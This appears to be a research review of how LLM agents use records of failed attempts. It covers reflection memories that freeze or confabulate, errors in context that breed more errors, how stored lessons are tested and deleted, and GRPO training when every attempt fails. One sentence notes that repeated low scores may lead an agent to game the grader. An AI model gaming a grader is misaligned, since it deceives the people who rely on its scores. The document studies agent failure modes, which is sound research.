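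A reflection counts as a near-copy if its text has a similarity of at least 0.85 to an earlier one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The near-copy rate excludes the first reflection, which has no earlier one to match, so if an agent writes five reflections and the last three are near-copies, the rate is 3/4, or 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call the memory "frozen" when the rate is 0.5 or higher.

Of the 50 tasks with at least one reflection, 16 (32%) had frozen memories. None of the 121 reflections for those tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The environment had presented the correct instruction at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues call this "memory confabulation", after the psychological term for mistaking invented memories for real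 ones.

The repetition rate measures wording, so it cannot show whether a reflection is true. It will be high for an agent that repeats a correct diagnosis and low for one that keeps rephrasing a false belief. Checking for the object's name is also a rough test, because "Search the drawers before the cabinets" could be good advice without naming the object.

Tasks with frozen memories took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve, and the others took 1.5. The rank correlation between the repetition rate and the number of attempts was 0.81, but part of it comes from how the rate is defined. A task solved after one failure has only one reflection, with no earlier one to copy, so only tasks with several failures can have a high rate.

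Dixit and colleagues found frozen memories in 55 of 67 WebShop tasks (82%), but in only 4 of 23 HumanEval programming problems (17%). They suggest that a bare failure score leaves the model to guess what went wrong, while a unit test identifies the case that failed. This explanation is plausible, but shopping and programming tasks differ in many other ways.

The paper's HotpotQA figures appear to measure whether the agent answered correctly rather than how often its reflections repeat, so they provide no evidence about repetition. The 46 of 100 questions that the paper lists as frozen are those the agent never answered correctly in seven attempts. The paper gives an average repetition rate of 0.059 but describes it as the rate at which the agent corrected a wrong answer on its next attempt. It then compares this figure with 64% for ALFWorld and 83% for WebShop, which are repetition rates.

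### Did the memory cause the failures?

A repetitive memory could result from a hard task rather than cause the failure. Dixit and colleagues therefore reran the 16 tasks with GPT-3.5, wiping its memory before every attempt. With up to ten attempts per task, the agent solved only two, both of which required examining an object under a lamp. They report 1 trial for each, compared with 7 and 8 in the original logs. They conclude that memory hurt the agent on these two tasks and that the other 14 were too hard for it with or without memory.

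Even the evidence from the two rescued tasks is weaker than it looks. The paper reports that the original agent solved 0 of the 16 tasks, but it also lists an original number of "trials to solve" for each. These numbers add up to 121, which is also the number of reflections. Since the agent writes one reflection after each failure, the column seems to count failed attempts before a success. GPT-4o-mini's total of 142 reflections fits this reading, since it equals ten for each of the 14 tasks that model failed and one for each of the two it solved.

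If this reading is right, the original agent eventually solved all or nearly all of the 16 tasks, 12 of them within ten attempts. Without memory, the agent failed ten of those 12. Some other difference between the reruns and the original runs, such as the version of GPT-3.5, is a more likely explanation than memory helping with ten tasks and harming two. If so, neither comparison isolates the effect of memory. A better test would run the same model several times under the same conditions, with and without the stored reflections.

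This reading also makes the count of 0 out of 121 puzzling, because an agent that had pursued a tomato for 14 attempts would probably not go on to deliver a mug. The researchers may have accidentally matched some logs with the wrong tasks, which would produce the same pattern, and the paper describes no check for this. Such a complete failure to name the object is surprising, because GPT-3 named the right mug and lamp in the reflection that Shinn and colleagues published.

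### Two attempts to repair the reflections

Dixit and colleagues tested two fixes on the same 16 tasks, again with up to ten attempts. One was a structured reflection, in which the model had to quote the failed action and the environment's response, give the cause in one sentence, and write a plan that named exact objects. With this format, the agent solved the same two tasks it had solved without memory.

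In the other repair, a program extracts signs of failure from the trajectory. It looks for actions that produced the response "Nothing happens" and for repeated actions that suggest a loop. The reflecting model receives this list with the task instruction, explains each failure in one sentence and writes a new plan.

This raised the share of reflections that named the right object from 0% to 86% (134 of 156) and lowered the average repetition rate from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, including one that it had failed both without memory and with structured reflection. That task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp, but for its first three attempts the agent followed a search route that belonged to a different room. The extracted failures led it to look for another lamp.

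Correct naming rose partly because the new prompt states the task on a separate line and asks for exact object names. It also did not lead to many solved tasks. With ordinary Reflexion, GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but solved only two tasks. Its repetition rate was still 0.53, so a model can repeat itself without mistaking the task. In one task it also failed in a new way, copying the numbered advice from its reflections into its actions, and for nine attempts in a row the environment responded to every step with "Nothing happens".

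On the four frozen HumanEval problems, the program extracted the failing test and the type of error. The agent solved two problems before the repair and two after, gaining one and losing another. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems on its first attempt and wrote no reflections for them, so they were scored as zero. On the other two problems, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00.

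### Errors in the context lead to more errors

Other studies provide stronger causal evidence, because the researchers insert the errors themselves and compare the results with a clean context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how a failed tool call affects the next one. Let π(a | C) be the probability that a model writes the call *a* when its context is *C*. The "corrective gain" from recording a failure is

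G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C with the failed call and its error message).

*G* is positive when the record of a failed call makes the model less likely to repeat that call. It was negative for all six models in the experiment. Among the four possible calls Gumaan compared, the failed call's average share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the call had worked. This preserved 83% of the effect, so most of it came from the presence of the call rather than from misreading the error. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls did not help either. But the models are tiny, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the larger ones in each family copied less. When writing their most likely response, two of the six never reproduced the failed call exactly.

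In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in 11 much larger reasoning models. They gave each model a problem along with one or two wrong solutions, and told it to check these before writing its own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The next table shows the results for 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
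|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |

The models copied wrong answers and also reproduced some of the structure of the wrong solutions. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, and each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. When a model had seen a wrong solution, its new solutions had trees more similar to that solution's tree. Labelling the solution as wrong did not remove the effect, and accuracy still fell substantially on most benchmarks. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own work, its accuracy declined from round to round, while taking the most common of several independent answers improved accuracy.

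Cheng and colleagues chose problems that three of the models sometimes solved, not ones on which every attempt had failed. A clean attempt therefore had a fair chance of success, which the wrong solutions could reduce. On a task that an agent almost never solves, wrong solutions could barely lower the success rate further.

Long tasks show the same pattern within a single run. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, the model received another word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured whether it updated the total correctly at turn 100. An update counted as correct even if the previous total was wrong, so earlier errors could not lower the score directly. Accuracy still fell as the share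 of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the paper calls "self-conditioning".

Sinha and colleagues read the annotated agent failures in AgentDebug's dataset and estimate that about 48% of those in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA resemble self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because it is hard to judge from an annotation whether an earlier error caused a later one.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) describes the effect on retries with a simple model. A task has *T* steps, and an attempt succeeds only if every step does. In a clean context, each step fails with probability ε₀. After a failed attempt, that record stays in the context and the probability rises to ε₁. The chance of success is therefore

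(1 − ε₀)^T on the first attempt and (1 − ε₁)^T on each retry.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has 20 steps and the error rate per step rises from 2% to 5% after a failed attempt stays in the context. The chance of success then falls from 67% to 36%. The chance that three attempts all fail is about 4% if each starts with a clean context, but about 14% if the failures stay in the context. The agent may therefore fail every attempt at some tasks that it could have solved from a clean start. According to Gumaan, fitting this model to SWE-bench Verified data gives an error rate 7.1 times higher after a failure, and assuming independent retries overstates pass@3 by 17.4 percentage points.

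### Errors that pass from task to task

Agents also imitate records they retrieve from earlier tasks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, one each for querying health records, planning driving paths and identifying network attacks. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, even when that output was wrong.

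Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini. Compared with using a small, fixed set of examples, storing every run lowered the success rate from 16.9% to 13.0% on health records and from 40.5% to 32.5% on driving, and barely changed it on network attacks. Storing only runs that matched the right answer raised the rate to 38.9% on health records and 50.9% on driving. Imitation therefore helps when the memory contains good examples, which an agent that has only failed does not have.

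Deleting a false lesson may not end its influence, because the agent may already have acted on it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this "error reproduction". Suppose a shopping agent stores the false rule that the cheapest matching product is always correct. It follows the rule in later tasks, so the trajectories from those tasks contain many cheap purchases. A model that looks for lessons in those trajectories may infer the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original.

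Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this in six combinations of model and benchmark. They flagged a stored rule as suspect if agents that retrieved it had a success rate at least 5 percentage points lower than agents that did not. In most combinations, rules derived from runs with suspect rules were more likely to be suspect. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld. The correlation may not be causal, since difficult tasks could produce both the old rule and the new one.

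A more direct comparison shows that storing such guidance can hurt. The agents wrote guidance for each new task and either discarded it afterwards or stored it for later tasks. On new ALFWorld tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 96.0% of the time when discarding and 92.7% when storing. Both models also did better on WebShop when they discarded their guidance. The stored guidance included lessons from successful runs, so the experiment does not show how much of the harm came from lessons from failed ones.

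### Do stronger or reasoning models escape?

In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which could follow a long, correct history almost perfectly, became less accurate when the history contained errors. Reasoning made a bigger difference than size. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the history did not include the reasoning behind them.

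Cheng and colleagues tested only reasoning models, and most were still affected. One difference is that their prompt told the model to examine the wrong solution, while in the addition task a model could ignore its earlier mistakes. Diagnostic feedback is closer to their setup, because the agent is meant to read about its failures.

The strongest models in that study lost little accuracy. Across the four sets of mathematics problems, one or two wrong solutions lowered GPT-5's accuracy by at most about 6 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro's by at most about 4. However, each set had only 10 to 21 problems, and Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them without help, so the tests may have been too easy to show an effect.

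Strong models still get stuck on harder interactive tasks. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examines 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview in environments whose rules the agent has to discover. In 38 runs, the agent settled early on a poor strategy without testing alternatives, and in 13 it repeated invalid actions despite negative feedback.

Reasoning can also entrench an error within a single answer. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed reasoning by Qwen3-4B at different points and had the model continue from each. The model often recovered from the early points but rarely from later ones. *AhaPro* (2026) tested newer models on rebus puzzles, in which pictures stand for words. When it removed the earlier reasoning but kept the evidence, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max became 31.7 and 38.6 percentage points less likely to keep a wrong answer. However, the models found the right answer only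 slightly more often, and some of their correct answers became wrong.

Recent models also differ greatly in how often they change a failed approach. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had models control simulated robots directly. After choosing a wrong approach to part of a task, such as gripping a block from an angle that could not work, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated it on 76% of its retries and recovered 2% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.1 recovered 26% of the time. The experiment did not remove the failed steps from the context, so it is unclear whether the models were copying them or would have chosen the same approach anyway.

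### When a record of failure widens the search

A record can also help an agent abandon a failed approach. In one of Sharma and colleagues' robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra failed all five attempts. It then wrote a text prompt based on those failures and succeeded in three of five new attempts. After it revised the prompt using these attempts as well, it succeeded five times out of five.

This result from a strong recent model is promising, but it comes from a single task and has no retry baseline. If the first prompt had made no difference, all three successes in the ten attempts would still have fallen in the second group of five about one time in twelve. The revised prompt also drew on those three successes, so it is no longer an example of learning only from failure.

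An agent with no record of a failed call may repeat it. In Gumaan's experiments, erasing the failed call and starting again produced more exact repetition than any other method, 2.6 times as much as leaving the call in place. The models always produced their most likely response, so the same context led to the same call. Replacing the call with a short description of the error removed 76% of the harmful effect and almost all exact repeats. The description changed the context without giving the model the failed call to copy.

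*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) gives another reason to keep some record of a failure. In follow-up tests, agents did not always stop when they should have after a failed exchange was removed from their context. An agent that cannot see that a service has refused its request may keep sending it.

The wording and scope of the record also matter. *DELTAMEM* (2026) records the exact actions that failed, with the environment's responses, and plausible approaches that the agent has not yet tried. For the font task, such a record could note that changing the paragraph style affected only one document, and list the program-wide options as untested. A ban on "the settings menus" would rule out much more than the attempt had shown to fail. Lessons can also be too broad when an agent applies them to another task. In *BenchTrace*, advice from one game reduced progress in another. However, *DELTAMEM*'s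 format could encourage the copying that Gumaan found in small models, because it includes the exact failed actions.

*Traverse* (2026) describes a similar use of failure records in web search. In one successful run, the agent had assumed that the person it was looking for was on a team's current roster. When the search stalled, it recorded that this assumption had failed, started again with a fresh context and looked at former players. This run was selected as an illustration, so it does not show how often the behaviour occurs. *MemArbiter* (2026) reports more systematic data on a memory that adjusts what it shows the agent after a failure. With this memory, agents immediately repeated a failed action in 26.7% of cases, compared with 47.1% with ordinary retrieval. This is an association, and the difference may have other causes.

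A record is more likely to help if its diagnosis is based on something the environment did. "The shop rejected the certificate" can correct a false theory about the order of the steps, while a guess based only on a score of zero may repeat that theory. Wang and colleagues tested how much correct content matters by giving Qwen3-Coder-Next prepared advice on 30 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. It solved 23% of the tasks without advice, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. With incorrect rules it solved only about one task fewer than with no advice, so this small test is better evidence that correct advice helps than that incorrect advice harms.

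Whether the record helps more than it harms also depends on how often the agent would succeed without it. A misleading record can lower the success rate by up to 50 percentage points if the agent would otherwise succeed on half of its attempts, but by at most one point if it would succeed on 1% of them. But the record may also lead the agent to waste attempts on a false theory, carry that theory into other tasks, or respond to repeated low scores by gaming the grader.

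A false lesson can also do more harm the longer the agent keeps it. If the agent makes five attempts at one task, the lesson can spoil at most the four that follow the first failure. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* points out that in an agent that runs for weeks, the same lesson could influence thousands of decisions.

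## How can wrong lessons be prevented, found and removed?

A false lesson can mislead an agent on every later attempt that uses it, so it is best to catch it early. The first chance to do so is when a model writes the lesson.

### Writing lessons that evidence can refute

When every attempt at a task has failed, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ask their analysing model for strategies that "might lead to success". But they pass these strategies to the next agent with the introduction "here's what you should know" and an instruction to pay attention to what has worked. Nothing has worked yet on such a task, so the agent receives guesses presented as facts.

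A more careful lesson would separate what happened from the explanation. For the font task, it might read:

- Observation: at step 9, the agent set the default paragraph style to Times New Roman. The score was 0.
- Hypothesis: this setting affects only the open document.
- Prediction: a new blank document will still use the old font.
- Refuted if: the new document opens in Times New Roman.
- Not yet tried: the program-wide options.

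This format is based on judgement, and no experiment has tested all of it. In the closest test, Dixit and colleagues' structured reflection did no better than no memory. A quotation proves the step happened, but the explanation can still be wrong. The prediction is probably the most useful part, because the next attempt can check it even if the score is 0 again.

It also helps to link each lesson to its evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' TQG-Exp, a lesson can record the kind of trajectory it came from, such as a near miss, but the format has no field for the step. A model later combines lessons from several tasks into general ones without seeing the trajectories, so it cannot check whether a lesson wrongly attributes a failure to a harmless step.

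A successful run at a similar task can supply some of the missing contrast. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *M-Plan*, think it is difficult to improve lessons from a failed run alone, so their system also shows the model the most similar success in its memory. However, the system revises its list of milestones only after a success, because they believe most failures come from not following them. In the font task, this rule could preserve the original mistake, because milestones that said to use the styles panel would stay the same however many times the agent failed.

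### Do several critics catch more errors than one?

A model that misunderstands a task may also misdiagnose why it failed. *MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a HumanEval problem that asks for the sum of the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, the model's reflection said that the function should "double the difference" of the elements, apparently because of the function's name. The model then rewrote the program for this invented task.

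Multi-Agent Reflexion replaces the single reflecting model with several critics and a judge, all of them GPT-3.5. On HotPotQA, one critic checks each claim for evidence, another questions assumptions, a third compares the answer with the exact question, and a fourth suggests unusual interpretations. The critics debate for up to two rounds, and the judge turns the debate into one reflection.

With five attempts at each of 100 HotPotQA questions, ordinary Reflexion reached 44% accuracy and the version with critics reached 47%, a three-question difference that is too small to rule out chance. On HumanEval, ordinary Reflexion scored 76.4% and the version with critics scored 82.6%, but the latter had up to three attempts, while the paper describes only two for ordinary Reflexion.

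The extra attempt could explain much of that gain. Ordinary Reflexion's one retry raised the score from 67.1% to 76.4%, so it solved about 28% of the problems that had failed. If another retry solved 28% of the rest, the score would reach about 83% without extra critics. This estimate is probably too high, because the remaining problems are harder. But the critics also tripled the number of model calls, and Ozer and colleagues did not test ordinary Reflexion with the same number of calls.

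The paper notes that a model's underlying reasoning often stays the same when it plays different characters, so a critic from another model family may be a better choice. This is a judgement, but it fits the OSWorld result in which one attempt each by four models solved slightly more tasks than ten attempts by GPT-5. Storing the two most plausible explanations may also be better than storing a single consensus, because the critics can all agree on a wrong explanation.

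### Testing with and without the lesson

TQG-Exp tests lessons by comparing the four attempts that the agent makes with them and the four it makes without. For each group, a program calculates the average trajectory quality loss and adds the share of attempts that failed. It scales both results to between 0 and 1, and the lessons' advantage is

A = loss without lessons − loss with lessons.

Each lesson has a utility, *u*, which affects how often the system retrieves it. After the comparison, the program updates it:

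u ← (1 − β)u + βA.

The number β sets how quickly new results replace old ones. Suppose β is 0.3, a lesson's utility is 0.10, and the program divides each loss by its upper limit, 3. The average process quality (PQ) is 0.5 in both groups.

| | Without lessons | With lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Average trajectory loss | 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |
| Share of failures | 0.75 | 0.25 |
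| Group loss | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled loss | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The advantage is 0.33, so the new utility is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.33, or 0.17.

If all eight attempts fail, each group's loss is 3 minus its average process quality. Under the same scaling, the advantage becomes

A = (average PQ with lessons − average PQ without) / 3.

Only process quality can now affect the result, and it measures how tidy an attempt was. Suppose a new lesson for the font task is to go straight to the styles panel. The agent wastes fewer steps, so average process quality rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The advantage is 0.10, and the lesson's utility rises from 0 to 0.03, even though the method cannot work.

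Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExpHarness*, also compare attempts with and without lessons, but use the task score. Their reward is

r = (score with lessons − score without) + η × score with lessons,

where η sets the weight of the second term. With binary scores, *r* is 0 whenever both attempts fail. This test cannot identify a helpful lesson on an unsolved task, but it also doesn't reward one for making failures tidier.

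Small groups of attempts can also mislead when some attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time with or without a useless lesson, and makes four attempts each way, there is a 23% chance that at least one attempt with the lesson succeeds while all four without it fail (0.344 × 0.656), which would make the lesson look helpful.

TQG-Exp also leaves out lessons from the task it is testing. The comparison therefore shows whether a lesson helps with similar tasks, which is useful for a shared memory. A developer would have to change this rule to find out whether a lesson from eight failures helps with the task that produced it.

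### Asking a model which advice helped

Another option, which takes less compute, is to have a model review the old advice. In the second round of their feedback experiment, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave the analysing model the previous advice and the new trajectories. They asked it to identify which parts of the advice had helped or harmed, explain why, and refine the advice.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the most informative case, because the first round of advice had made it worse. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell from 67.3% to 63.2%, then rose to 66.2% after the refinement. The model may have found and removed harmful advice. But no control runs kept the old advice, so the recovery could also be due to chance.

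A model has little evidence for this review. It may have to judge 20 pieces of advice from three runs, and the agent read all 20 before each run. The trajectories show whether the agent followed a piece of advice, but not what it would have done otherwise. A direct test would remove one piece at a time. Running four attempts with each of the 20 shorter lists and four with the full list would take 84 attempts, or about $60 at 72 cents each. If every attempt still scored 0, the scores would not show which advice helped or hurt.

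The failures-only prompt leaves out this review, although it might be most useful there. The model doesn't need a successful attempt to check whether the agent followed each earlier recommendation and whether the expected change appeared, but it would need the earlier advice in its prompt.

### Choosing which stored lessons to show

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons from both successful and failed runs. A model decides whether each run succeeded without seeing the true result, then writes the lessons. The system adds them to memory without testing them, and later retrieves those whose source tasks most resemble the new task.

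On the web tasks of WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%. AWM, which stores routines from successful runs, reached 44.1%. The two methods differ in more than their use of failures, so this comparison does not show how much the failures contributed. When Zhang and colleagues ran ReasoningBank on WebShop, both of their models did slightly worse than without memory. One fell from 42.3% to 39.7% and the other from 51.7% to 49.3%. A lesson retrieved by similarity alone can be relevant but wrong.

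Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, therefore give each stored experience a utility as well. Their system first finds similar experiences, then ranks them by similarity and utility with equal weight. After each attempt, it updates the experiences that the agent read:

new utility = old utility + 0.3 × (reward − old utility).

New experiences start with a utility of 0. If a failure also has a reward of 0, an experience used only in failed attempts keeps a utility of 0, the same as one never used. The rule can also penalise good advice. An experience with a utility of 0.8 falls to about 0.05 after eight failures in a row, even if its advice is correct and the task is impossible. The paired design in TQG-Exp reduces this problem, because an impossible task makes both groups fail.

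Most of the paper's tests measure the cumulative success rate, the share of tasks solved at least once in ten rounds. This is useful evidence for the all-failed case, because after the first round the rate rises only when the agent solves a task it failed in every earlier round.

| Tasks and model | One attempt | Ten attempts, no memory | Ten rounds, feedback from the same task | Ten rounds, MemRL |
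|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system tasks, GPT-4o mini | 67.4% | 75.6% | 71.4% | 80.4% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5 mini | 77.7% | 92.8% | 93.0% | 98.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro | 35.7% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 60.6% |

Feedback from the same task did worse than plain retrying in the first row, about as well in the second and better in the third. MemRL beat retrying in all three, but it could use successes from other tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, those successes gave it no advantage over feedback from the same question. The researchers attribute this to the questions having little in common.

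About 12% of the experiences with the highest utility (0.9 to 1.0) came from failed attempts. So a record of failure can be useful, at least for other tasks that the agent later solves. But the agent reads up to five experiences at a time and the system gives them all the same reward, so a poor one can gain credit from the others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest Shapley values as a possible solution.

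Retrieved memories also use tokens. In the TQG-Exp experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used about 114,000 tokens per ALFWorld attempt with MemRL and 27,000 without memory. But one attempt with MemRL succeeded on 90.0% of tasks in familiar rooms, while three attempts without memory solved 76.4% of them using about 81,000 tokens. With TQG-Exp's shorter lessons, the success rate rose to 96.2%, using 38,000 tokens per attempt. These figures exclude the tokens used to build the memories.

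How a system edits its memory can also matter. In Bai and colleagues' failures-only experiments, ACE, which adds entries, solved more tasks in all six settings than Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its whole sheet. This may be because a complete rewrite can lose a correct lesson or change its meaning, but the methods also differ in other ways.

### Revising and deleting lessons

When TQG-Exp produces a new general lesson, a model compares it with the existing ones, then adds it, merges it with a similar one, uses it to correct an old one, or discards it. A correction lowers the old lesson's utility, because the earlier results came from the uncorrected text.

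The memory for lessons about single tasks holds at most 300. Once it is full, the program removes those with the lowest value of

u + c√(log(1 + N) / (1 + n)),

where *n* is how often the system has retrieved the lesson, *N* is the total number of retrievals, and *c* is 0.05. The second term protects lessons that have had little chance to prove themselves. After 1,000 retrievals, an unused lesson with a utility of 0 scores 0.13. A lesson with a utility of 0.05 that the agent has read 37 times scores 0.07, so the program would delete it first.

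In the ALFWorld experiment, the memory did not fill up until the seventh of ten rounds. Until then, a bad lesson about a single task could fall in the ranking but stayed in the memory. In this report's judgement, a developer could instead delete a lesson as soon as its prediction fails. Checking any lessons derived from it also seems sensible, because Wang and colleagues found signs that agents can recreate a false rule from runs that followed it.

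### Keeping other approaches open

Even a well-managed memory can lead an agent to try the same idea in every attempt. A developer can reserve some attempts for other approaches, though the drawbacks depend on the method.

| Method | Cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt without memory | One attempt each time | The agent may make the same mistake again |
| Attempt with a deliberately different strategy | One attempt each time | The new strategy may be worse |
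| Restart from an earlier state | The remaining part of an attempt | The mistake may have come before that state |

Attempts without memory are also the control group for testing lessons. TQG-Exp runs half its training attempts this way, or 4,000 of 8,000 over ten rounds with 100 tasks. That is a reasonable number for a memory that will be used on many tasks, but a large one for a single task.

A new strategy has to change the part of the old one that may be wrong. In the font task, an agent told to avoid the styles panel could write a script that changes the same document. It would be better to tell the agent to "find a setting that also affects new documents."

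Restarting partway through an attempt takes the fewest steps when the suspected error came late. If a 100-step attempt went wrong at step 60, continuing from there takes 40 steps. A replay test with five runs of the new action and five of the original would take 400 steps, as many as four full attempts. Restarting partway through helps little if the agent misunderstood the goal from the start.

### A procedure after eight failures

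Suppose the font task has failed eight times, and the agent read stored advice before most of the attempts. The following procedure uses about five more attempts, or about $3.60 at 72 cents each, before the result needs confirming.

1. Check the instruction and the grader, and run a reference solution if one exists. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, most of the problems that o3 did not solve consistently had serious flaws. If the task is infeasible, stop here.

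2. Remove the old advice and failed trajectories from the agent's context, but keep a short list of what it tried. Cheng and colleagues found that wrong solutions in the context made most models less accurate. The short list is a judgement, supported by Gumaan's results with brief error descriptions in small models.

3. Give the analysing model program-extracted failure signals and the exact instruction. In Dixit and colleagues' experiment, this made reflections far more likely to name the right object. Also ask which approaches the attempts have in common. That question is a judgement, but here it would reveal that all eight changed only the open document.

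4. Ask a different model for two explanations, each with a quoted step and a prediction. One might be that the agent did not save the change, and the other that the change affects only one document. Allow the model to return no explanation, as TQG-Exp does. The rest of this step is a judgement.

5. Have the agent run an experiment that separates the explanations. It can reopen the document and then create a blank one. In Chandra and colleagues' physics puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better when it could experiment than when it could only reason, although experimenting also gave it more chances. This should take no more than one attempt.

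6. Make four fresh attempts: two with the surviving lesson, one with a different strategy and one without advice. VEX², which also divides attempts among strategies, beat plain retrying in Bai and colleagues' experiments. The exact division is a judgement. If the lesson raises the chance of success to 50%, at least one of its two attempts will succeed 75% of the time.

7. If an attempt with the lesson passes, run four more with it and four without it before adding it to a shared memory. One success is weak evidence, because agents in Canale and Soulis's replays sometimes succeeded without any correction. The group size comes from TQG-Exp, and applying it to a single task is a judgement.

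8. If all four attempts fail, delete any lesson whose prediction was wrong. Keep a lesson marked as untested if the agent never carried out its advice. Then give the task to a person or a stronger model, along with the list of approaches tried and the results of the experiment. This step is a judgement.

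## Can a model be trained on groups of attempts that all failed?

A developer can use failed attempts to change an agent's weights instead of giving it feedback as text. SaMuLe trains a model to write better reflections, but most of the methods below train the model that acts. They use reinforcement learning, which makes well-scored behaviour more likely. One widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each training task several times and compares the scores, which do not differ when every attempt fails.

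Most of these experiments train models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, often on mathematics or programming problems. They are better evidence of how the methods work than of how much the leading agents of late 2026 would gain.

### Why equal scores produce no update

GRPO gives each attempt an advantage:

A = (the attempt's reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

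The training program computes the weight change that would make the attempt more likely, then multiplies that change by the advantage. The attempt therefore becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has one of −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average of 0, and the standard deviation is also 0. To avoid dividing by 0, programs either add a tiny number to the standard deviation or set the advantage to 0 directly. Either way, every advantage is 0 and the attempts have no effect on the weights, however large the training step. Some versions of GRPO also pull the model back toward its starting point, but that adds no information about the task.

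A group in which every attempt succeeds has the same problem, so GRPO needs a mixed group. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* attempts is mixed is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Chance of success (p) | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% |

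At p = 0.02, about 85% of groups of eight give the model nothing to learn from, and it makes about 54 attempts to produce each mixed group. Doubling the group size nearly doubles the share of mixed groups, but each group takes twice as many attempts.

The rare successes do have a strong effect, judging by the advantage of 2.65. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* that these large advantages make up, on average, for the groups that have no effect. The updates are therefore rare and erratic, but training does not systematically neglect hard tasks. If *p* is effectively zero, though, no updates occur.

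### How common are all-failed groups?

In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. All 16 attempts failed in nearly 45% of groups early in training and about 35% at the end.

The share of groups in which every attempt fails depends heavily on the model. Zhang and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3.5 on programming problems. Every attempt failed in 98% of groups with the 2-billion-parameter model and in 13.4% with the largest. With the largest model, every attempt succeeded in another 27.9% of groups. For all four models, at least 37% of groups had the same reward for every attempt.

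That is far more than you would expect from the average success rates. If every problem had the same success rate, anywhere between 30% and 70%, fewer than 6% of groups of eight attempts would have equal rewards. The models must have solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never.

A common response is to discard groups with equal rewards and draw new tasks until enough groups have mixed rewards. This fills each training batch with useful comparisons, but the model then gets no training on the tasks it never solves.

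### Changing the scores of failed attempts

Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, add an imaginary success to every group before calculating the advantages. With eight real failures and one imaginary success, the average reward is 1/9 and the standard deviation is 0.314, so each failure has an advantage of

(0 − 1/9) / 0.314 ≈ −0.35.

(The paper's worked examples use a slightly different standard deviation, which would give −0.33.) The model is now less likely to repeat any of the eight attempts. The imaginary success contains no actions, so it only affects the calculation.

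Such penalties can make training unstable. An earlier method gave every wrong answer a fixed advantage of −1, and in one run the number of fully solved questions fell sharply while the number of wrong answers rose sharply. Nan and colleagues therefore set a tighter limit on how far one update can lower an attempt's probability.

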